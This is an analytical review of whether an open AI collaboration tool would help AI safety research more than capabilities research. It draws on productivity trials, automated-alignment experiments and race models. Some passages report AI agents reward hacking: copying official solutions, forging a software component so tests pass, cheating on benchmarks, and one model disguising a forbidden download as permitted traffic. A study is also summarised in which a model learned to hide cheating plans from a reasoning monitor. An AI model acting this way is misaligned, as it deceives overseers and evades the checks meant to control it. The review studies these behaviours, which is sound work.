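Christiano's case for openness drew on his expectation in 2023 that agents would consist of language models doing tasks people could understand and passing the results along in plain words. He thought such an agent would take steps a human would approve of, without anyone having to give it a measurable target to exploit. It therefore seemed to him that agents could become as useful as people before they showed any serious reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

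He also argued that, at any given level of ability, the world would be safer with better agent designs and smaller models. People can inspect the steps between parts of an agent, but not what happens inside a large neural network.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He expected end-to-end training to be the fastest route to capable agents. In this approach, a developer rewards a model for succeeding at long tasks in complicated environments, without specifying the method. He thought this would produce systems that were hard to inspect or align. He guessed that if OpenAI wanted good agents, it would do a lot of this training and add a fairly simple harness that didn't matter much to performance. Christiano guessed that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference.

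The harness comparisons support Habryka's view. Performance depends far more on the model than on the harness, and a harness of about 100 lines often does as well as a commercial product. Training on outcomes, which Christiano expected to matter little, produced the reasoning models. Christiano's preferred combination of a small model and a clever harness never beat the larger model on the hardest questions in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

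Christiano was too optimistic about reward hacking. When Dan and colleagues let agents use the internet, one frontier model copied the official solution word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. With the source blocked, it succeeded on only 237 of those tasks. Other agents could not download a software component they needed, so they forged one. The forgeries passed the tests on the agent's own machine but failed on a clean machine. In one run, Gemini disguised a forbidden download as permitted traffic. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on real AI research problems, reports signs of subtler reward hacking by Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code.

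In early runs by Liu and Han, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from the web in 71% of attempts, which a human programmer might also do if nobody had forbidden it. Forging a component so that a test passes is much harder to excuse, but Dan and colleagues found only a handful of cases. They stopped most of the cheating by cutting off the agent's network access and testing its work on a fresh machine. That supports a narrower version of Christiano's view, that people can make an agent safer by controlling how it interacts with the world.

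He was more accurate about whether agents would reason in words. He offered to bet that the performance gaps between models answering immediately, reasoning in writing and using tools would widen. The success of reasoning models suggests that the gap between immediate answers and written reasoning did. Habryka predicted that written reasoning would become a less faithful record of how a model reached its answer, and that models would increasingly do the same work internally. Later, in the comments, someone else cited research in which models struggled to combine even two facts without writing anything down. Habryka replied that models already handle most ordinary questions without visible reasoning and need it only for the hardest.

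Evidence from OpenAI partly supports each of them. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation*, used one model to monitor another's reasoning during programming tasks. This monitor caught far more cheating than one that saw only the actions, because the reasoning often included the plan to cheat. But when the researchers penalised the model for reasoning that revealed cheating, it learned to leave the plan out and continued to cheat. Written reasoning can therefore remain informative if developers avoid training it to look good, but the builder of a collaboration tool has no control over that training.

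## Whether safety research or capabilities research gains more

A tool that adds little on average could still reduce risk if most of the gain went to safety research. *(draft) Cyborg software should be open (?)* argues that this is true of tools for reading and writing. It describes capabilities research as very empirical work that consists of writing code and running experiments on many chips. It describes alignment research as mostly reading and writing posts, thinking about concepts and convincing people that advanced AI is dangerous. A program for working with text should therefore help alignment researchers more.

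The author gave little evidence for this, mainly a podcast in which two AI researchers described AI research as very empirical. The author also acknowledged that some alignment work, such as mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network is computing, looks like general AI research.

### Time spent and help received

Abram Demski's experience suggests the opposite, since he found that the models of 2024 helped with programming but not with alignment theory. In *LLMs for Alignment Research*, he called the two jobs comparable because both involve formalizing an informal description, as a program in one case and a set of axioms in the other.

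Demski wasn't sure why the results were so different. Models have probably seen much less mathematical philosophy than code, and the philosophy may be harder. Demski also suggested that models tend to help beginners more than experts, so the contrast might only show that Demski was a better safety researcher than programmer. Claude 3, which had just come out, seemed somewhat better at theory, but Demski supposed that it had improved at programming too. Models have improved a lot since then, so this 2024 impression is weak evidence about current ones.

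The draft's argument is about how researchers spend their time, and Demski's is about how well a model does the work. The gain depends on both. Suppose a theorist spends 80% of the week reading and writing, and a tool makes that part 5% faster. The week's work then goes only about 4% faster. If a capabilities researcher spends 70% of the week coding and a coding agent doubles the speed of that part, the week's work goes 54% faster. The time safety researchers spend on text gives them an advantage only if the tool is good at the kind of text they need.

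Both descriptions fit theorists better than they fit the rest of the field. An analysis posted on LessWrong in 2026 classified 477 technical safety papers and posts, nearly all from before 2026, by how much their main result depended on capable AI models. Only 59, about 12%, needed no AI model. An AI model did the classifying, and the sample left out the campaigning and policy work that the draft counts as part of alignment. Even so, most technical safety researchers seem to spend much of their time running experiments on models, and coding agents help with that for the same reasons they help a capabilities team.

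### When safety gains more and still falls behind

A tool that helps safety research more than capabilities research may still not help it enough to finish in time. Suppose safety researchers need 10 years to finish their work, and 4 of those years can't be shortened because they're spent on things like waiting for institutions to act. If dangerous capabilities are 8 years away, the safety work will finish 2 years late. Now suppose a tool speeds up the other 6 years of safety work by a factor of 1.5, so that the total falls to 4 + 6/1.5 = 8 years. The table shows how the outcome depends on the tool's effect on capabilities research.

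| Speed-up of safety work | Speed-up of capabilities work | Safety ready (years) | Dangerous capabilities arrive (years) | Shortfall (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 8 | 6.67 | 1.33 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.4 | 8 | 5.71 | 2.29 |

In the last row, safety research gained more than capabilities research, but the world is still worse off because the tool brought dangerous capabilities forward by 2.29 years and safety by only 2. If safety researchers could speed up all 10 years of their work, the shortfall would drop to 0.95 years with the same two factors.

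Closing the gap completely is harder. If capabilities work speeds up by a factor of 1.2, safety work has to speed up by a factor of 2.25. If capabilities work doubles in speed, dangerous capabilities arrive in 4 years, and no tool can speed up safety work enough to finish by then. The draft's author came to feel that publication was justified only if the balance overwhelmingly favoured alignment, and this arithmetic gives that intuition some support.

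Some alignment researchers think the fixed part is much larger than 4 years in 10. In one version of their argument, alignment takes 1,000 person-years, and many people can share 900 of them. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years of continuous thought, because someone has to find the right concepts before anyone can build on them. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, losing two years leaves too little time to solve these problems, no matter how much of the shared work gets done. These numbers are invented too, but they show why a large gain in experiments might not make up for lost time.

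A tool for thinking might shorten the continuous part, which adding researchers can't do. Dupuis and janus hoped for something like this. In the example, if the tool also cut the fixed 4 years to 3, the shortfall in the last row would fall from 2.29 years to 1.29. Nobody has shown that any existing tool does this for conceptual work.

Capabilities research also has slow parts, because companies have to wait for chips, data centres and long training runs. If 3 of the 8 years were spent waiting, a speed-up of 1.4 would apply only to the other 5. Dangerous capabilities would then arrive in 6.57 years instead of 5.71, and the shortfall would be 1.43 years, which is shorter than it would be without the tool. So whether the tool shortens or lengthens the shortfall depends on how much of each field's work is waiting, and nobody knows those shares well.

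The number of users matters too, since a public tool reaches far more people outside safety research than inside it. Steiner's rough count for 2023 was 300 people in alignment and 300,000 in AI as a whole. But how much a tool speeds up a field depends on the share of its researchers who use it. If 60% of a field adopts a tool that makes each user 1.5 times as productive, the field's output rises by a factor of 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.3.

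Suppose 60% of researchers in each field adopt the tool, and it makes its users 1.5 times as fast in safety and 1.4 times as fast in capabilities. Safety research as a whole then moves 1.3 times as fast and capabilities research 1.24 times as fast, and the shortfall in the original example rises to 2.16 years. If only 10% of capabilities researchers adopt it, their field moves 1.04 times as fast and the shortfall falls to 0.92 years, even though the tool still has 30,000 users in capabilities research and 180 in safety.

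Headcount matters more for discoveries, because one person who finds a better way to use a model can pass it on to everyone, as happened with chain-of-thought prompting. If each user were equally likely to find the next such trick, it would be about 167 times as likely to come from one of the 30,000 as from one of the 180. The comparison is crude, because most people who work on AI don't work on the most advanced models, but it counts against a public release even when the shares look favourable.

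### What trials and surveys have measured

No published study appears to have given safety researchers and capabilities researchers the same tool and compared their gains. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that it was unclear whether productivity gains differ between safety teams and other teams. They suspected that safety might be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. Most of the evidence is about programming, which researchers in both fields do.

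In a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025, developers took 19% longer to do coding tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The trial involved 16 experienced open-source developers, who carried out 246 tasks on projects they were already working on (Fortune, 2025). They described each task before METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI for it. The developers had expected AI to speed them up, and they overestimated its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

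*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) cautions that developers with much more practice might have gained from the same tools. This caveat matters for programs like Loom, which their advocates expect people to take months to learn. The trial was also limited to the AI of early 2025, before most developers had adopted coding agents.

In August 2025, METR began trying to repeat the experiment with newer tools. The new study (METR, 2026) included 57 developers, ten from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. This time, METR estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero, and METR didn't trust either figure because developers had become unwilling to work without AI.

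Some developers declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them and doesn't affect the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds three of the five that AI speeds up, AI helps with only two of the remaining seven, and the measured saving falls to 14%. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people more selective. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they had trouble saying how long a task had taken.

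METR concluded that its estimates were probably too low. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes the speed-up from newer models as material, but calls this kind of trial unreliable. A trial with alignment theorists would have a further problem, because it's much harder to agree on when conceptual work is finished than on when a bug is fixed.

Surveys don't require taking AI away from people, but they depend on people's judgment. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent said AI made their work 3 times as fast. METR also asked respondents in several ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

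Gains in speed and value can differ because AI makes some low-priority tasks quick enough to do. For example, a researcher might have an agent build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but if the project hardly needs one, the research advances very little. The shortfall example needs figures for value because it depends on when each field reaches its goal. If AI tools as a whole multiplied progress in both fields by 1.4, the shortfall in that example would grow from 2 years to 2.57, and at a factor of 2 it would reach 3 years. One more tool would add only a small part of that increase.

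METR's staff, who test AI systems for dangerous abilities, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR leaned weakly towards the explanation that its staff know about the earlier trial and have become more cautious in judging their own productivity, in which case the smaller gains would not show that safety work benefits less. It also considered that they might do different kinds of tasks.

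The sample wasn't representative either. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, although the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

Epoch AI studied the output of 41 core contributors to Codex's public code rather than asking engineers about their work. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to write each change without AI. By the models' estimates, in the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the days when a contributor made changes yielded work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. The 2% figure is based on only 101 days of contributions, and the share was about 1% in the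 second half of 2025, so most of the increase came in 2026.

Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. The three models' estimates also differed, and for the median change the highest was 2.5 times the lowest. The study still gives some idea of how quickly output is rising among people who build AI tools, but there is no matching study of safety researchers.

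AI companies have reported larger productivity gains among their own staff. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who reported using Claude in 60% of their work and being 50% more productive, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. Anthropic later asked 16 staff about Claude Opus 4.6, and they estimated gains of 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%. For Claude Mythos Preview, the company seemed to report a fourfold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that public information left too much about this claim unclear.

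These figures may not be comparable, and they are still self-reports. A fourfold gain for each employee also does not mean that a company makes progress four times as fast. If engineers prepare an experiment in one day instead of four, but the computers still take three weeks to run it, the result arrives only three days earlier.

Companies such as Anthropic employ both safety and capabilities researchers, so they could find out which group gains more by asking both groups the same questions. Chan and colleagues recommend this and consider staff surveys one of the most straightforward ways to start. They also suggest randomised comparisons of people working with and without AI, though these take much more effort.

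### Safety research done by AI agents

Experiments in which AI agents do safety research give more direct evidence about what current models can contribute. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects the answer to depend on how easily people can check the work. Some tasks have a number to improve, such as a benchmark score. Much alignment research looks like ordinary science, which people are fairly good at judging. Conceptual alignment research is the hardest to judge, because people can often check it only by thinking about it, and experts disagree about which existing work is good.

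Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on how a weak AI model can train a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. Progress on this problem can be measured with a single number, which is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 if it performs as well as it possibly could. For example, if the teacher answers 60% of questions correctly and the strong model could reach 80%, a result of 65% scores 0.25.

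Two human researchers spent seven days improving four known methods and reached a score of 0.23. Anthropic then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with tools, a slightly different starting point and access to a shared forum. After five more days and 800 hours of combined work, the copies reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics tasks and 0.47 on coding tasks that the agents hadn't seen.

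When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, it found no statistically significant improvement, though it tested only that method. The agents also cheated. On mathematics tasks, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. Anthropic disqualified such entries. It had also deliberately chosen a problem with one objective score, and noted that alignment research, unlike capabilities research, often involves much fuzzier problems.

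In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported a larger experiment, in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 trained small models to stop misbehaving in ten ways, including deceiving users, flattering those who sought it and revealing private information. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and saw its benchmark scores before trying again. The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. Their methods also worked on larger models and on tests the agents hadn't seen.

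For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods. On deception, the human proposals closed 20% of the gap on average, while the agents closed 85%. The agents had an advantage, because they could learn from more than a hundred attempts and the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents took about six hours, on average, to overtake the best human ideas. They cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

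Starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results. Detailed human direction did help in the experiment by Weston's team, but the task there was to create a benchmark, which involves deciding what is worth measuring, whereas Chen and colleagues gave their agents the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose what to measure, agents search for methods, and people then refine the best methods.

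Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5 try to fix an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't had most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This was much better than the April result on a production model. However, the benchmarks cover only misbehaviour that people already know how to measure, and Anthropic didn't test whether the gains survive extensive further training. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 2.4% of about 1,600 research records.

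Together these experiments weaken Demski's pessimism for a large part of safety research. Models can now produce more than garbage on safety problems, provided somebody has turned the problem into a score. The experiments are much weaker evidence about the theoretical work Demski was describing. They also don't show that safety gains more than capabilities, because problems with a clear score are at least as common in capabilities research.

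One LessWrong writer forecast which field AI would speed up first by rating five areas of each on seven factors, such as the quality of feedback and the need for new insights. Capabilities areas generally ranked higher, except for finding better algorithms for a model's initial training, which requires a lot of computing power. Alignment theory ranked last. The writer had spent about a week on the forecast and asked readers to take it lightly, and a commenter pointed out that it assumed capabilities research needs less creativity. The writer's suggested remedies include building more benchmarks for safety problems. The agents in the August experiment were able to make progress because they had a benchmark.

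Anthropic published the harness from that experiment so that others could use it to align their own models. The harness is dual-use, since a capabilities team could replace the safety benchmarks with tests of programming skill and run a similar loop. But publishing it, like publishing Loom's code, probably helps a small safety group more than a leading AI company, which could easily build such a loop itself.

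### Tools that capabilities teams already have

The draft makes a similar point about programming, where "great coding tools already exist". Capabilities researchers have Claude Code, Codex and many competitors, so they gain little from one more coding tool. The harness comparisons support this, since switching between good harnesses usually changed results much less than switching models did. But safety researchers can use the same products, so they also gain little from another one. The argument favours safety only if a new tool does something existing products don't, and does it mainly for safety researchers.

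A program for reading and thinking might qualify, but good coding agents also make such a program more useful to capabilities researchers. Suppose a capabilities researcher's project takes 20 hours of reading and writing and 80 hours of coding. A tool that doubles the speed of the reading and writing saves 10 hours out of 100. If coding agents have already cut the coding to 20 hours, the same tool saves 10 hours out of 40.

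The table applies this calculation to three imaginary researchers. Each figure shows how many times faster the whole project goes with the reading and writing tool than without it.

| Researcher | Reading and writing / coding (hours) | Gain before coding agents | Gain once agents make coding four times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment theorist | 80 / 20 | 1.67 | 1.89 |
| Experimental safety researcher | 30 / 70 | 1.18 | 1.46 |
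| Capabilities researcher | 20 / 80 | 1.11 | 1.33 |

Safety researchers gain more than capabilities researchers in every case. But if all safety work were like the experimental researcher's, the shortfall in the earlier example, which is 2 years without the tool, would be 1.9 years with it before coding agents and 2.11 years after them. The tool goes from slightly helpful to slightly harmful because, after coding agents, capabilities researchers spend more of their remaining time on reading, writing and deciding what to try. If all safety work were like the theorist's, the tool would help in both periods, reducing the shortfall to 0.4 years before coding agents and 1.18 years after them.

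The theorist's figures also depend on the tool doubling the speed of conceptual work, which Demski found models couldn't do in 2024. A tool that could do this might help capabilities research more than the table suggests, because that research involves some conceptual work too.

The case for release is therefore strongest for tools whose usefulness depends on something particular to safety research. Software that helps an interpretability researcher label the parts of a neural network, or compares an alignment proposal with known objections, would save a capabilities team less time than a general workspace for ideas. Carlsmith says people may have to build some things specially, including user interfaces, before AI can do alignment research well. He worries that nobody will do this work, even when the models are capable enough. Commercial developers have less reason to do it than to improve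 a coding agent with millions of customers.

### Two feedback loops

The shortfall example treats each speed-up as a single event, but research on AI also changes the tools that researchers use next. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which are better at building the next ones. In the safety loop, while AI systems are still safe, people use them to improve alignment methods, judge risks and strengthen society's ability to hold back AI development. That lets people safely use more capable systems, which can do more of the same work.

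Carlsmith thinks the safety loop has to outpace the capability loop or restrain it. If AI takes over capabilities research while alignment research still depends on slow and scarce human labour, he expects people will quickly build systems they can't control, unless they deliberately slow down. On this view, refusing to use AI for safety work is dangerous too. But he also worries that using AI for safety work could speed up capabilities.

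The capabilities feedback loop starts with an advantage over the safety loop. A company that finds a way to improve its models can use it immediately and earn money from the result. A safety result contributes to its loop only if companies adopt it or it helps people decide when to stop. An alignment theorist who publishes twice as many papers has therefore not necessarily doubled their contribution to safety, which is another reason to prefer METR's measure of value to its measure of speed.

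Carlsmith pays special attention to a "sweet spot", a period when AI systems can greatly improve safety work but can't yet take control from people. He isn't sure it will occur or last long enough to be useful. Suppose it would last two years, but a tool makes safety work 1.5 times as fast and capabilities work 1.4 times as fast. The period shrinks to 1.43 years. Safety researchers can then do 2.14 years' worth of the work the tool speeds up, a gain of 7%, but they have 29% less time for everything the tool can't speed up.

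Delaying dangerous capabilities gives every kind of safety work more time. In the original example, the same pair of speed-ups raised the shortfall from 2 years to 2.29, and a delay of about three and a half months would cancel that increase. A tool that helped people evaluate the danger and agree on such a delay could therefore be worth releasing even if it sped up capabilities research almost as much as safety research.

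## Whether seeing what AI can do makes people cautious or makes them invest

People are unlikely to accept a delay unless they think AI is becoming dangerous, and *(draft) Cyborg software should be open (?)* expects open tools to help convince them. The argument is that a better tool shows what models can do, the people who see it change their minds about AI, and some of them start working on safety. Only a fraction of people get through each step, so the final number may be small. Suppose 10,000 people see a tool, 20% of them conclude that AI is more powerful than they thought, and 2% of that group change what they work on. That leaves 40 people, and the release could still do harm if 30 of them go to companies building more powerful models.

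The draft's author showed an earlier version to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and couldn't find a good answer to its objections:

- Researchers who see how powerful AI is may want to build more of it.
- A demonstration may speed up capabilities research as well as alignment research.
- Belief may not be what holds people back, because many researchers who fully accept the risk of extinction still work on capabilities.

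Claude agreed that people don't want humanity to go extinct, but said that this doesn't predict their behaviour well. Most people who believe in climate change don't change their lives much, people smoke although they know it kills, and engineers kept working on nuclear weapons after the Manhattan Project. Claude suggested that people discount large future risks, assume somebody else will solve the problem, and follow more immediate incentives, such as a career or an interesting problem.

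These examples concern individuals, and governments can behave differently. Many smokers ignored the evidence that smoking kills, but the same evidence helped persuade governments to tax cigarettes and ban smoking in many public places. Similarly, the AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026 worked for the companies building the most powerful models, which fits Claude's point that belief alone doesn't make people stop. But their concern led them to ask for government help in slowing everyone down together.

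### Trying AI and reading about it

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that AI systems became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted in 2021. This unexpectedly fast progress came mostly from better models, not better interfaces.

Visible progress can correct such mistakes. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites a large survey in which the release of ChatGPT significantly changed how AI researchers judged progress towards human-level AI. Field also tested whether reading could change experts' minds. The 111 participants, mostly academics, rated nine statements about AI risk, read a randomly assigned text, and rated the statements again. The four texts were an explanation of the alignment problem, a vivid story about the near future,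 a warning about other technologies and, for comparison, an ordinary magazine article about AI.

Concern rose slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so the survey could easily have missed a small effect. Agreement with one statement also had limited room to rise, because 77% already agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. There was plenty of room for change on other statements, since 43% thought people generally overstate those risks.

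In an experiment where people used AI themselves, it clearly made them less cautious about AI, the opposite of the effect hoped for in the draft. In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (*Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024) gave 1,041 working-age adults in the UK three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging two opposing arguments, and answering questions about a difficult text. They encouraged a randomly chosen 504 people to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. Afterwards, the people assigned to ChatGPT were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of it, and 5 to 8 points more likely to expect benefits from it.

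The participants became more supportive of government retraining programmes but not more worried about their own jobs. Most of those who used ChatGPT found it useful. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people expected to gain from AI themselves but thought others might need help.

The experiment counts against the idea that an open collaboration tool would make people cautious by showing them what AI can do, because using the tool would be much the same experience. People would use it for their own work and, if it were good, would probably like it. However, the session lasted about half an hour, the tasks were harmless, and everyone in the study already had a ChatGPT account, although 23% said they never used it. Someone who watched a model break into a computer might react very differently.

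In *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025) found that talking to a chatbot made people less afraid of that chatbot and more realistic about its abilities. It also reduced their fear of AI in familiar uses such as medicine, but not in more abstract or speculative ones. Using a writing tool may therefore have little effect on what someone thinks about superintelligence.

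Experiments that tell people about technology without letting them use it have had mixed results. Haslberger and colleagues describe one in Spain in which information about the risks of new technology increased support for slowing it down. In another series of studies, information about automation changed what people believed would happen but not which policies they wanted. The second result supports Claude's objection that belief may not be the obstacle.

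A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that American adults who knew more about current AI capabilities were more likely to support strong regulation. This fits the idea that seeing what AI can do makes people cautious. But people who already worry about AI may read more about it, so the survey doesn't show that knowledge caused their support for regulation.

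### What risk specialists expected

In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, faced a decision similar to a tool builder's. Ajeya Cotra, who worked there, wanted to pay researchers to build benchmarks for AI agents and to study what language models could do in the real world. According to *Open Phil releases RFPs for LLM benchmarks and forecasting*, a summary of the two funding calls, the benchmarks were meant to help researchers with very different views agree on whether extreme AI capabilities and risks were plausible in the near future.

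Cotra expected the work to bring superhuman AI closer, because good measurements might attract investors or help researchers improve their models. Cotra still thought it was worth doing, because it could convince people that powerful AI was near, if that was true, and make it possible to tie precautions to capabilities. Cotra asked 47 senior specialists in existential risk from AI whether the funding would do more good than harm, to avoid acting against the judgment of most informed people.

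Cotra's *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (2023) received replies from 30 of the 47 people asked. Eleven were positive, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Even if everyone who didn't reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 (53%) would have been in favour. Respondents' first instincts were less settled, with 16 liking the idea and 11 feeling torn.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, answered "No idea". Soares thought some visibility into capabilities was probably necessary, but that tests might miss the real problems and give people a false sense of security. Soares also thought that even accurate tests might not help, because nobody had a workable plan for responding to dangerous capabilities, and people might simply train models until the warning signs disappeared, without fixing the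 cause. Soares would have preferred immediate hard limits on capabilities, along with work on other approaches to AI.

Oliver Habryka leaned positive, but thought the answer depended on what the money bought. Habryka thought training runs costing less than about $1 million were probably fine. A $5 million run that trained advanced language models in many game environments seemed bad, because the money would go directly toward more capable agents. Habryka also thought that slowing AI down was good, and wasn't persuaded that humanity could handle superhuman AI better now than later.

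The survey is good evidence that risk specialists favoured measuring capabilities in public, at least in 2023. It's weaker evidence about releasing tools, since Open Philanthropy excluded projects to construct more capable agents or tools. The respondents were also predicting how other people would react, and one of them was Christiano, who guessed that the benefits of sharing such information are 5 to 10 times the harms.

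Measuring and building also overlapped somewhat. Max Nadeau, who presented the funding calls in a webinar, is quoted in a forum post that Nonlinear republished as a podcast. He said that people constructing a benchmark would often put some effort into a capable agent, to show accurately what existing models could do, although most of the effort should go into measurement. A poor interface makes a model look less capable than it is, so an evaluator who wants an accurate result has to build a good one.

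### When rivals are watching

Companies may react differently from the public to seeing what AI can do, because they compete with each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this competition as a race between teams to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winning team's AI works with a probability equal to the team's chosen safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, the enmity, runs from 0 (the team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). Every team chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what the others choose.

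If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1, a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 means no risk. If a team knows only its own capability, it takes risks when that capability is low. A weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, so its risk-taking is less likely to cause a disaster when μ is high.

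The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance of capabilities is the safest case. Knowing a rival's capability usually adds to the danger, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and taking risks matters more than skill.

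Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2013 that AI developers were close to complete ignorance, because they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. An impressive tool could reduce that ignorance for everyone at once, which in their model counts against releasing or even demonstrating it. But the model includes only the competing teams. It leaves out voters who might demand rules and governments that could enforce them, the people the 2024 draft is mainly meant to reach.

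The model also assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their version, the chance of winning depends on the gap between the two scores and on a number m, which measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 1/(1 + e^(−0.2m)) of the time, which is 55% if m is 1 and 98% if m is 20. In one of their examples, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if m is above about 6. Below that, rivals who are close together gain too little from cutting corners.

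Emery-Xu and colleagues find historical cases in which revealing a capability spurred a rival to invest, and others in which hiding it did. The United States had given its satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and it launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. But secrecy can also cause a race. Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles in the 1950s without showing how many they had, and American estimates ran into the hundreds. By 1961 the United States had built 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had only four.

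Hidden progress also makes it harder for companies to slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety improves at a fixed rate, and once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When that risk is low, the firms race. When it is high enough, each has reason to hold back even if it can't see what the other is doing. In between, they can hold their AI to the pace of safety only if each can find out soon enough that the other has sped up.

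Suppose safety advances at 40% of a firm's top speed, and a firm can hide its work for six months. A firm that races while its rival keeps pace with safety gains 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 months of top-speed progress on its rival before the rival can respond. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through an outside evaluator such as METR. Their model supports telling rivals how capable an unreleased system is, which a firm can do without giving them the system.

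A published tool can help weaker competitors catch up, as well as inform them. In the first model, that is dangerous because a narrow lead makes the leader cut corners. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) likewise found that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. A harness that helps every weaker competitor could therefore do harm that a published test result would not.

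### What followed ChatGPT

The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 is the closest thing to a real test of the draft's argument. OpenAI was already selling developers access to similar models. ChatGPT added some further training and a free chat window, which let anyone see what such a model could do.

In January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's public release, Microsoft announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. But Microsoft had first invested in 2019 and knew the technology well, so the release can't be the whole reason.

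Some people also urged caution after ChatGPT's launch. On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) describes the letter as one of many expressions of fear after the launch. Two months later, prominent scientists and company leaders signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that twenty-eight countries then signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI, and that by May 2024 eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes.

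Public opinion became more wary too. Among local officials in the United States, support for regulating AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 1,500 people in each of two waves and found less acceptance of AI in the second. *Support for AI Development* (2024), which polled about eleven American adults a day, found that support for further AI development fell on average.

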